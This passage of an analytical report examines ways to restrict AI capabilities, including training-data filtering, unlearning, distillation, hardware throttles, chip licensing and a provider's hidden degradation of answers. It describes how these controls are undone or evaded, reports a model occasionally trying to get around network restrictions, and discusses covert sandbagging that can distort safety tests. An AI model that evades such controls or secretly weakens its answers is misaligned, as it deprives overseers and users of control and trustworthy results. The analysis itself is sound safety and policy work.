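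According to Siddiqui and colleagues, filtering works only if it catches almost every document that gives rise to the skill. Suppose a collection of a billion documents contains a million about writing exploits. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly removes 1% of the rest leaves 10,000 exploit documents in the data. It also discards about 10 million harmless documents, or about ten for every harmful one it catches. Many of those would probably be about programming, since programming documents resemble exploit documents most, and losing them would make the model worse at programming.

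Nobody can reliably predict which documents produce a given skill. If the skill survives data filtering, the developer has to adjust the filter and train again. Retraining a frontier model is extremely expensive and costs far more than correcting a mistake in a steering vector.

Siddiqui and colleagues also report an argument against filtering. A model that has never seen harmful material may represent it poorly, which could make it harder to control later. Some researchers therefore prefer to keep such material and alter or add to it so that later training can control the skill better, and they claim this works better than filtering alone in many cases. That may be right for a hosted model with other safeguards, but it is less persuasive for open weights, because a user who downloads the model can undo the later training.

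Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models. Siddiqui and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on this point, whose subtitle claims that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight LLMs". An attacker who wants to restore a suppressed skill only has to undo the suppression. If the model never learned the skill, the attacker must collect the missing material and train the model on it. How much work this takes depends on the skill. A model that already programs well may need little extra training to write exploits, while a model that knows no virology would need more to learn that subject.

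### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer prepares a forget set, with examples of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, and a retain set, with examples of what the model should still do. A simple method adjusts the weights so that predictions get worse on the forget set but stay good on the retain set.

Siddiqui and colleagues explain that filtering needs to find nearly all of the targeted data, whereas many unlearning methods can work from a partial but accurate forget set. A few hundred clear examples of exploits might stand in for the million documents in the original data. Unlearning also takes far less compute than training a new model.

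The incomplete examples also make success hard to define. The developer wants the model to lose the general ability to write exploits, not just the exploits in the forget set, but no list of test questions covers the whole ability. The model may have kept the skill and learned only to avoid the forget set's wording. Unlearned knowledge sometimes re-emerges because an attacker trained the model further, and sometimes by accident. The accidental cases matter to the insurer because fine-tuning the model on harmless claim letters could restore the exploit writing that the provider had unlearned, so the provider would have to test for exploits again.

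Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. A simulated attacker repeatedly tries to bring the skill back, often by fine-tuning the model, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the attacker fail. Siddiqui and colleagues say this takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The result also depends on the simulated attacker being at least as good as the real one.

### Training a narrower model

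In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. Training the student only on the teacher's claim drafts does not directly teach it to write exploits.

Distillation may also strengthen unlearning, as the title of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) claims. An unlearned model can still hold traces of a skill in its weights. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the answers of the unlearned model, its teacher, so if those answers no longer show the skill, little of it should pass to the student. The argument is weaker when the student starts as a copy of the teacher or of another model that already has the skill.

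A developer can also choose the training data by hand instead of copying a teacher. Siddiqui and colleagues call this curation and cite work on narrow AI by Michaud and colleagues (2025). The developer lists the wanted abilities and gathers data only for those, whereas filtering removes harmful material from a full dataset. Curation follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny by default. Its weakness is that nobody can list in advance every ability a task needs. A claims model needs to handle dates and policy wording, but it may also need enough chemistry to tell whether a cleaning fluid could have started a fire.

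The insurer has good material for training a narrow model, since its handlers sign or correct 125,000 drafts a year. But at 10 hard claims a day, it would collect only 2,500 examples of those in 250 working days. That may be too few to learn from, so the insurer would still need the separate service for hard claims. It would also need the provider's agreement. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, flag attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. Alternatively, the provider could train the narrow model itself and rent it to the insurer.

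### Reduced cyber ability in Chinese models

In autumn 2026, three Chinese developers applied data filtering to very large models and announced that they had limited the models' offensive cyber ability. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

Of the three, only Moonshot's has a published before-and-after figure. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material and tasks on finding software flaws had ended up in two stages of its training. One was mid-training, which comes after the main training on general text and uses more selected data. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept general programming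 material.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unrestricted version succeeded 90.5% of the time on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released version 81.0%. No outside party had verified the figures.

The comparison is well designed because it changes little besides the training data, but the measured effect is small. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twice with the restricted model would succeed at least once 96% of the time, more often than someone who tried once with the unrestricted model. Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 limits exploit writing much more, although Anthropic measured it on a different test.

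K3.1 Pro also scored higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which could already attack some networks. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a test of K3 on a simulated company network with no active defenders, where a full attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concludes that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

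Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company conceded K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models. Removing the skill would have been much harder, and an 81% success rate shows that the filtering did not come close to doing so.

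Tencent described a broader filter for its Hy4 model. According to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, in The Straits Times, the company left out training material on exploit development, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It kept defensive material about identifying and fixing flaws. The article also reports that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk in helping users break into software. "No higher risk" is a weak standard if the models already available can write exploits. Tencent said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

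Alibaba likewise kept data for detecting and correcting flaws and removed data meant to improve attacks. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company's own experts judged that Qwen4-Max had become substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* reports that nobody outside the company had verified the model's safety results. Alibaba also withheld the weights and promised to release smaller versions of the model. Withholding the weights may protect more than filtering the data does, because Alibaba still controls who uses the full model and with what safeguards.

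Tencent and Alibaba both assume that training can separate defence from attack. Opus 4.8's results give this some support, since it nearly matched Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but not at writing exploits. However, an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and a model trained to find flaws does that for him. A skilled human or another model could then finish the exploit.

The developers also had a commercial reason to announce such limits. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Under the draft, models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face restrictions abroad. A company that wants to sell overseas therefore benefits if officials believe its model is weak at hacking. This incentive makes outside tests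 more important, though the companies' claims may still be true.

Such tests would have to add to a small body of published safety results. According to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found in October that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31.

For open weights, the most useful test would measure how quickly the model regains the ability to write exploits when someone trains it on the missing material. Moonshot's 81% is for the model as released, before any further training. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". His assessment seems fair for a developer that has already decided to release its weights.

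Z.AI, another Chinese developer, took a different precaution with its GLM-5.3 model. Before publishing the weights in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The warnings protect only organisations that receive them and act on them, but that protection holds even if someone modifies the model.

### What a thief would get

The methods differ most in what happens when the weights leave the provider's control.

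| Method | Reversing it | Cost to the provider | Selectivity | If someone steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank dial | Change a setting, for each request | One round of further training; extra runs if requests escalate | Separated school subjects in one very small model | The thief turns the dial to full |
| Steering vector | Stop adding the vector | Very low | Depends on whether the skill has a direction of its own | The thief has the unsteered model |
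| Adapter | Unload it, for each customer | A short training run | Depends on the training examples | The thief leaves the adapter out |
| Data filtering | Train on the missing material | A new model, or at least new training stages | Depends on how well the filter sorts documents | The thief has to teach what the model never learned |
| Unlearning | No switch, though further training may undo it | Moderate | May damage related knowledge | Traces may let the skill return |
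| Narrow distillation | Go back to the teacher | Training a student, usually a smaller model | Keeps what the examples cover | The thief gets only the student |

With the rank dial, the provider could also delete the unused components from the insurer's copy alone, an option the table leaves out. At rank 128 out of 2,048, for example, it would keep the first 128 components and drop the other 1,920. A thief who took this copy couldn't turn the dial up, although further training might still restore some of the skill.

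Whether the insurer needs to remove a skill from its model depends on where the model runs. If the provider stores the full model in the same data centre, a thief will take the full model, and removing a skill from the insurer's copy protects little. The case for removal is much stronger if the insurer runs the model on its own servers, perhaps because claims contain medical records. Those servers would then hold the only copy a thief could reach, and a narrow student model that drafts claims and can't program would be worth far less to the thief than a frontier model with an adapter attached.

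## Slowing the model in hardware

A capable agent may be able to access the limits meant to restrain it. The claims assistant can only read a file and save a draft, but many coding agents can run commands and change files on the machine that hosts them. That machine may also hold the settings that restrict them. Anthropic has seen Claude Opus 5 try to get around network restrictions, though rarely.

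In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani, Malek and Wentzlaff of Princeton propose building a throttle into the chip itself. They assume that an agent may run any code on the host and that a human attacker may have physical possession of the chip, but that neither can alter its circuits. Software has no access to the throttle, so an agent that controls the whole machine still can't turn it off. They prefer a graded slowdown to a kill switch because a shutdown stops everything on the chip, which is hard to justify on suspicion alone.

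### Four controls on memory

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes many of the prompt's tokens at once. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. In both phases the chip fetches weights and other data from its main memory and keeps copies in a smaller, faster store called the L2 cache, which all its cores share.

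During prefill, the chip reuses the cached data for many tokens, so it slows down if the cache is too small. During decode, it does little arithmetic with each piece of data and spends much of its time waiting for the next, so it slows down if each piece takes longer to arrive. Ma and Forzani use this difference in their four controls:

- **Cache size.** Each piece of data can go into any of 16 slots, called ways. The control closes some of them to new data, and closing 14 leaves an eighth of the cache (engineers call this cutting its associativity).
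- **Cache latency.** The control holds every request to the cache for a set number of clock cycles.
- **Cache bandwidth.** The control lets at most one response leave each section of the cache every few cycles.
- **Shared-memory access.** Each core also has a small memory of its own, with 32 banks that it can use at the same time. The control reduces that to as few as 4.

Nobody has built a chip with these controls. Ma and Forzani tested them in a cycle-by-cycle simulation of a graphics processor (GPU), configured to resemble Nvidia's A100. They ran kernels, the small programs that do a model's matrix arithmetic, with shapes taken from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The table gives the results at one eighth of the normal resource, or eight times the normal latency. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

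| Control | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost | Extra flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No figure |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

The added circuitry is negligible for a chip with tens of billions of transistors, though the count of added circuits excludes those that would check whether a command to slow down is genuine.

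The cache-size control takes longest to settle because the closed slots keep their old data until the program no longer needs it. It takes 80,000 cycles, which Ma and Forzani convert to about 50 milliseconds on a chip running at 1,410 MHz. At that speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, so the control settles almost 900 times faster than they say. The latency control has no comparable figure because most of its delay shows up only at the end of a kernel.

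Ma and Forzani also report end-to-end results, but they did not run a complete model. They added up the simulated times of the five main kernels in each of the three models, which leaves out small operations and the gaps between kernels. The totals followed the same pattern as the table.

Decode attention was much less sensitive to cache latency than the other four kernels. Attention is the step in which the model uses earlier text. It took a small share of the time here because no request had more than 4,096 tokens, but that share grows with the length of the text. The latency control may therefore slow an agent working with a very long file by much less than 80%.

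The latency control also weakens as the chip processes more tokens together. Somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens at once, the three prefill controls become more effective than the latency control, so a throttle that must work for every workload needs at least two controls. Their effects usually overlap, so applying two cuts that each halve the speed usually leaves more than a quarter of the original speed.

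Ma and Forzani tried the controls on six ordinary GPU programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing. All but one slowed down far less than the language-model kernels did. The exception was a physics-style simulation that depends heavily on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, the obvious alternative, slowed almost everything.

### Slower or less able

Ma and Forzani treat a model's capability as proportional to both the quality and the speed of its output. On that definition, cutting the speed by 80% cuts capability by 80%. If capability instead means what a competent user can get a system to do, the same cut may not reduce it.

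Suppose a claim file has 20,000 tokens and the draft has 1,000. At full speed the assistant reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 100. Cutting the speed of either reading or writing by 80% makes that step take five times as long.

| Setting | Reading the file | Writing the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 4 s | 10 s | 14 s |
| Eight times the cache latency | 4.1 s | 50 s | About 54 s |
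| One eighth of the cache | 20 s | 10.3 s | About 30 s |

The draft is equally good in every row. If a hidden instruction in a letter causes the assistant to approve a fraudulent claim, the slower cache only delays the approval by 40 seconds.

Ma and Forzani point out that an operator who can't accept the delay has to switch to a weaker model, which does reduce capability. Turning down the reasoning effort would have a similar effect. But an attacker with time to spare has no reason to do either.

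Slowing a model therefore helps against harms that depend on speed. At a fifth of full speed, the 720,000-token break-in takes ten hours instead of two, and a scammer who sends messages around the clock sends a fifth as many. The 10 million tokens that some of AISI's cyber tasks needed would take almost six days to write instead of about 28 hours. That delay would stop an attacker who has to finish before a flaw is repaired the next day, but not one who has a week.

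A slowdown, like a token cap, does almost nothing to prevent harm that a short answer can cause. It also does little against patient work on a flaw that nobody else knows about. Ma and Forzani say that a slowdown gives investigators time, and that seems the right way to think of it if somebody is investigating.

### Adding chips

An operator can make up for the lost speed by using more chips. Five chips at a fifth of their normal speed produce as many tokens as one unthrottled chip, so five agents that divide the break-in among themselves could again finish it in about two hours. A single chain of reasoning is harder to speed up this way, because each token depends on the ones before it. Operators can also spread one model over several chips, but Ma and Forzani simulated only one chip, so their results don't show how much speed this would recover.

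A throttle therefore needs to account for every chip an attacker can use, much as a daily token cap has to cover all of a person's accounts. The cost of extra chips will stop some criminals but is unlikely to stop a state. A thief who copies the weights can also run them on chips without the throttle, and no chip now on the market has one.

### Who may slow the chip

Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect a dangerous model. They mention that the chip could contain a classifier, which would require much better methods for interpreting a model's internal computation, or receive a signal from a trusted outside authority, which they don't name. The provider could react fastest, but it loses revenue whenever it slows its own customers. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest but knows less about what the chips are doing.

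Whoever it is, the chip has to recognise a genuine command. For this Ma and Forzani refer to Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, who designed a stricter system. His chips contain thousands of small security blocks, each of which controls some essential operation and allows it only under a recent licence:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
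2. The authority uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that is fixed in its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance of operations. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The chip stores only the public key, so taking it apart reveals nothing that would help forge a licence. 10,000 such blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. A command to slow down, or to return to full speed, could use the same kind of signature.

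The two designs do opposite things when messages to the chip are blocked. A command to slow down has to reach the chip, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that a model or an attacker may try to block it. If the command is blocked, the chip stays at full speed, however tamper-proof the throttle is. Petrie's chips stop unless they keep receiving permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building without internet access. However, he suggests that licences last for days so that a network fault doesn't shut down honest users, and a misbehaving model could also keep running for those days. It would make sense to combine the two, with a command for a quick response and an expiring licence in case the command is blocked.

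Both designs also depend on the authority's keys. Someone who stole the private key could license any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of it would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends secure backups, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum, so that using a key requires several independent parties to cooperate.

NVIDIA's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls hardware backdoors and kill switches single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips, but Petrie's own list of attacks on the keys supports its concern. A throttle is less drastic than a kill switch, but someone who stole the key could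 slow a competitor's chips, and the competitor might mistake the slowdown for a software fault.

Ma and Forzani don't analyse false alarms. A false alarm would do the insurer little harm. About 63 claims arrive an hour over an eight-hour day, and at 54 seconds each they take 56 minutes, so one assistant could just keep up. But a provider whose chips are busy nearly all day would lose most of its capacity. The slowdown would also affect every customer on those chips, because the cache controls act on the whole chip. Only the shared-memory control can slow some cores without slowing the others. If each command expired after an hour unless the authority renewed it, a mistaken slowdown would at least end by itself.

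### Static limits and chip licences

Existing policy mostly limits chips before anyone buys them. US export controls, for example, cap the processing performance of chips sold to certain regions. A fixed limit needs no trigger and can't cause false alarms, but the buyer's chip never runs at full speed, even for harmless work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the controls don't stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips.

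Licences are more flexible. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a licence that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once that amount is used up, the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets another licence. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that some existing chips could support licensing within a year through a change to their firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Physical attacks could defeat firmware licensing, but an attacker might struggle to repeat them on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests firmware that limits a chip when it moves to an unauthorised place, but warns that this would not be perfectly secure.

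These proposals control who may use a chip. Ma and Forzani object that such controls don't help when the user is authorised but the model pursues aims of its own. The proposals also wouldn't enforce the insurer's limit, because a properly licensed provider could still serve the claims desk a model that can write exploits.

The more secure designs are also years away. Ansari found no working prototype of a chip that meters its own computation for regulators, and cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. US lawmakers are asking for less. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced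 AI chips sent abroad, which would help officials find a diverted chip but would not slow it.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold graphics cards that slow down one particular task. In early 2021, people were buying its cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers couldn't get them. That February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060's driver would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed (the hash rate) by about 50%. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, a company spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

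Nvidia itself broke the limiter within weeks. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that the company published a driver for developers that contained internal code and restored full mining speed in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. In May it added the limiter, now called Lite Hash Rate, to newly made cards of three other models. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* reports that the new cards' firmware does not work with older drivers that lack the limiter.

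Miners gradually got around the limiter. One mining program recovered about 70% of full speed, and users could reach 100% by mining two currencies at once. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that ran an RTX 3080 Ti at 117 million hashes a second, compared with 85 to 88 million before, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Some owners of the RTX 3060 said the software did nothing for their cards.

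The limiter still slowed miners considerably for about a year, which may have been all Nvidia needed. It was also easier to defeat than the Princeton design, because part of it was driver software on the owner's computer and it had to recognise a particular algorithm. Controls in the chip's circuits would avoid both weaknesses. But they would not prevent the mistake with the developer driver, because engineers testing a throttled chip also need a way to run it at full speed, and that method can leak.

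In October 2022, soon after Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, Nvidia apparently removed the limiter itself. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) suggests that the company wanted to clear unsold stock, and reports that the new driver's release notes didn't mention the change. A Reddit user shared the news after he ran a benchmark on his card and found that it mined twice as fast as before.

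## Stating the limit publicly

An owner of an Nvidia card could tell that the mining limiter was gone by measuring one number. A limit on a claims assistant is harder to check, and nobody can check it until the provider states exactly what it is. If the provider promises that the assistant is "restricted to insurance work" and a handler gets it to write a spreadsheet formula that adds up repair costs, it is unclear whether the provider has broken its promise. If the provider had instead promised that no answer to the claims desk would contain program code, one answer containing code would prove the promise false.

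### Four claims about one limit

A provider can make four kinds of claim about a limit:

- which weights it serves
- which settings apply, including the instructions, tools and filters around the weights
- what the resulting system can't do
- what share of traffic the limit covers

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Anthropic serves Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 from the same weights, so a customer who knows which weights answer its requests still doesn't know whether the cyber filters are on. Knowing the exact settings isn't enough to know what a system can do either, since Llama-3.2-1B still solved nearly all its puzzles at 6% of full rank. And if a limit works perfectly but covers only 99% of the insurer's 125,000 drafts a year, 1,250 drafts are still produced without it.

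For the claims desk, the provider could publish a statement like the one below. Model M is a made-up example. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights file, and any change to the file changes the code.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every request runs on Model M, version 4.1. The provider has given the inspector the file's fingerprint. |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort; at most 4,000 tokens per request and five requests per claim; system prompt 12; no web access and no tool for running programs; filter 3 blocks program code in every answer. The provider makes no other change to prompts, activations or weights for particular requests or users. |
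| Capability | A claims handler can't get a working exploit from the assistant. In December 2026, testers with a handler's access tried 299 times, including requests for exploits in plain English, and got none. |
| Traffic | All requests from the claims desk, which drafts about 490 of the 500 claims a day. |
| Exceptions | About 10 hard claims a day go to a separate service with its own statement. Engineers may run the assistant without the filter during repairs, on invented claims only. |
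| Who may lift it | The insurer's heads of claims and security, together and in writing. The provider publishes a new version of this statement before the change takes effect. |
| Dates | Version 1, valid from 1 January to 30 June 2027. It lapses early if the weights or settings change. |

The capability claim includes the number of attempts because "can't" means little without it. By the formula used earlier for test claims, 299 failures in a row give 95% confidence that attempts like the testers' succeed less than 1% of the time. The last sentence under "Settings" is there to rule out the kind of limit that Anthropic applied to Claude Fable 5.

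### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. On page 13, Anthropic announced that it would degrade some answers without telling the user, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

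The limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights such as an adapter. A researcher who asked how to spread a training run over 1,000 chips might get a plausible answer that left out the best method, with no sign that it had been limited. Anthropic did not say how much weaker the answers would be.

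It did estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For the customers it targeted, the share could be much higher. If those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic and made all the affected requests, the limit would have affected more than 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably send more than most customers, which would lower that share.

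Anthropic said its reason was that it was concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

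Researchers objected within hours, some mainly to the secrecy and others to the limit itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", although he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible safeguards. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

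Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised for keeping the limit secret, which it called "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. The limit on frontier development remained. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### What Anthropic hid

Press accounts differ on which requests Anthropic secretly limited, how it limited them and whether it had disclosed the limits. The original passage and the revised *System Card* (2026) resolve most of these differences. The table describes Anthropic's own apps.

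| Requests about | At launch on 9 June | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Biology and chemistry | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Distillation (copying the model through its answers) | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Frontier AI development | Weakened answer from Fable 5, without notice | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |

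WinBuzzer (2026) and the Homeland Security News Wire article mentioned earlier both report that the hidden limit applied to suspected distillation. In the original passage, however, Anthropic listed distillation under the visible safeguards. Distillation requests are easy to confuse with requests for help building a frontier model because a rival lab might make both, but somebody can build a frontier model without copying Claude.

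Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Fable 5 silently switched to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes the same switch, and Futurism describes users being quietly moved to weaker models. However, Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. In that case, checking which weights answered would not have revealed the limit.

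The documentation mentioned the restriction on page 13, although Engadget says it didn't. Users still had no way to tell whether the restriction had affected a particular answer. Anthropic's launch post described the visible fallback for the other three categories, so a customer who read only about those would have misunderstood how the model was restricted.

The limit was live for a day or two. The revised card refers to "the version of these safeguards we launched", although according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic "had planned" the limit, which suggests that it never ran. Anthropic also reports in the card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Weakening a model from inside can evidently disrupt its behaviour in ways that switching to a weaker model would not.

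The revised card now names the model that answers flagged requests, so outsiders can measure what those users get. But its section on these safeguards no longer includes the 0.03% estimate, and says only that they should not affect "the vast majority" of AI development or research.

### Whether to keep a limit secret

An attacker can probe a visible limit by rewording requests, so the provider needs a wide safety margin, which causes many false positives. A hidden limit gives the attacker no sign of which wordings the classifier catches. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it chose invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. After reversing the policy, Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives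 while it refined the classifiers.

However, a false positive does more harm when the user doesn't know about it. Without a notice, people may build on a weakened answer instead of rephrasing the question or trying another provider. They also can't report mistakes they don't see. On 10 June, the Understanding AI writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw that the biology safeguard had downgraded him. The next day, the question got a normal answer. If the downgrade had been hidden, he couldn't have reported it, and outsiders would have had to take Anthropic's word that such mistakes were rare.

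Secrecy is also least effective against the best-equipped opponents. A rival lab could give the model two matched sets of tasks, one worded to trigger the limit and one not, and compare the results. If the limit cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, about 80 tasks in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large lab can easily run that test, unlike a student who has only one failed training script.

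Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that the same machinery could make a model less honest on a sensitive subject, or bias it towards one company, and do so only for a particular political party or a single person. Outsiders would probably not notice, and governments could press companies to use the machinery this way. The article also notes that under Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published description of how it wants Claude to behave, Claude should make clear any way in which it is failing to help, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". The hidden limit made the system do what the model's training discourages. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind and publish standards for the whole deployed system as well as for the model.

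On balance, the provider should show the effect of a limit and keep the details of its detector secret. The insurer can state that a filter blocks program code without explaining how the filter recognises it. Attackers still learn when they have been caught, so the provider loses some of the benefit of secrecy. Hiding the effect too is easier to justify during a short investigation of one suspicious account than as a standing rule for everyone who asks about a subject.

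### How a hidden limit spoils a test

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 AI engineering tasks, of which it would normally solve 80%. A hidden limit applies to 50 of the tasks and halves the model's success rate on them. The model then solves 120 of the other 150 and 20 of the 50, so its score falls from 80% to 70%, and a rival that solves 75% appears better. Repeating the test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If the provider marks the 50 limited answers, the tester can report 80% on the unlimited tasks and 40% on the limited ones.

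WinBuzzer and Understanding AI both report that researchers feared this kind of distortion, but neither names a published result that it spoiled.

A hidden limit could cause a more dangerous error in a safety test. Testers find out whether a model could automate AI research by asking it to do AI research, which was the work this limit weakened. They might conclude that the model was further from automating research than it was. Their result would measure what the public could get from Fable 5, but not what Anthropic's own staff, or a thief with the weights, could do with the same model. The testers might also suspect the model of sandbagging when the provider had deliberately weakened it.

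Testers can account for a limit when they can see it. Anthropic labels its scores as Fable 5 with safeguards or Mythos 5 without them, and for one coding benchmark it gives the share of trials that fell back to Opus 4.8. It reports no separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, a test in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. UK AISI's published testing software records when a classifier declines a request and, usually, which policy area triggered it. Testers can also set it to pass declined requests to a named fallback model. These methods don't work when a limit gives no signal that it has been applied.

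### What each party needs to know

A claims handler needs the answer to come with a notice explaining that a limit applied, roughly why, which model answered, and where to take the work instead. The API sends this notice to the insurer's software, so the handler sees it only if the insurer's developers display it.

The insurer, as the business customer, needs information that its software can process. Anthropic returns the category of a refusal, such as "cyber", along with an explanation. It advises developers to show the explanation to users but not to write software that depends on the wording, which may change. A refusal by the model itself looks similar, so the software has to check the category to tell whether a classifier was responsible. The insurer should count these refusals by category, since a sudden rise could mean either an attack or a change in the classifier.

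A customer needs to know about a limit before signing a contract. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than for earlier Claude models and that software should treat refusals as a normal outcome. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the permitted fallback models, which for Fable 5.1 are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Software can also read the list, but only if it requests a test feature.

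An inspector needs the details the public version leaves out: the fingerprint, the full system prompt, the filter's rules, and logs of every exception. Above all, they need a complete list of the conditions under which the provider changes an answer, including any it hides from users. The inspector can then test requests that meet each condition alongside requests that don't.

### Disclosure duties in late 2026

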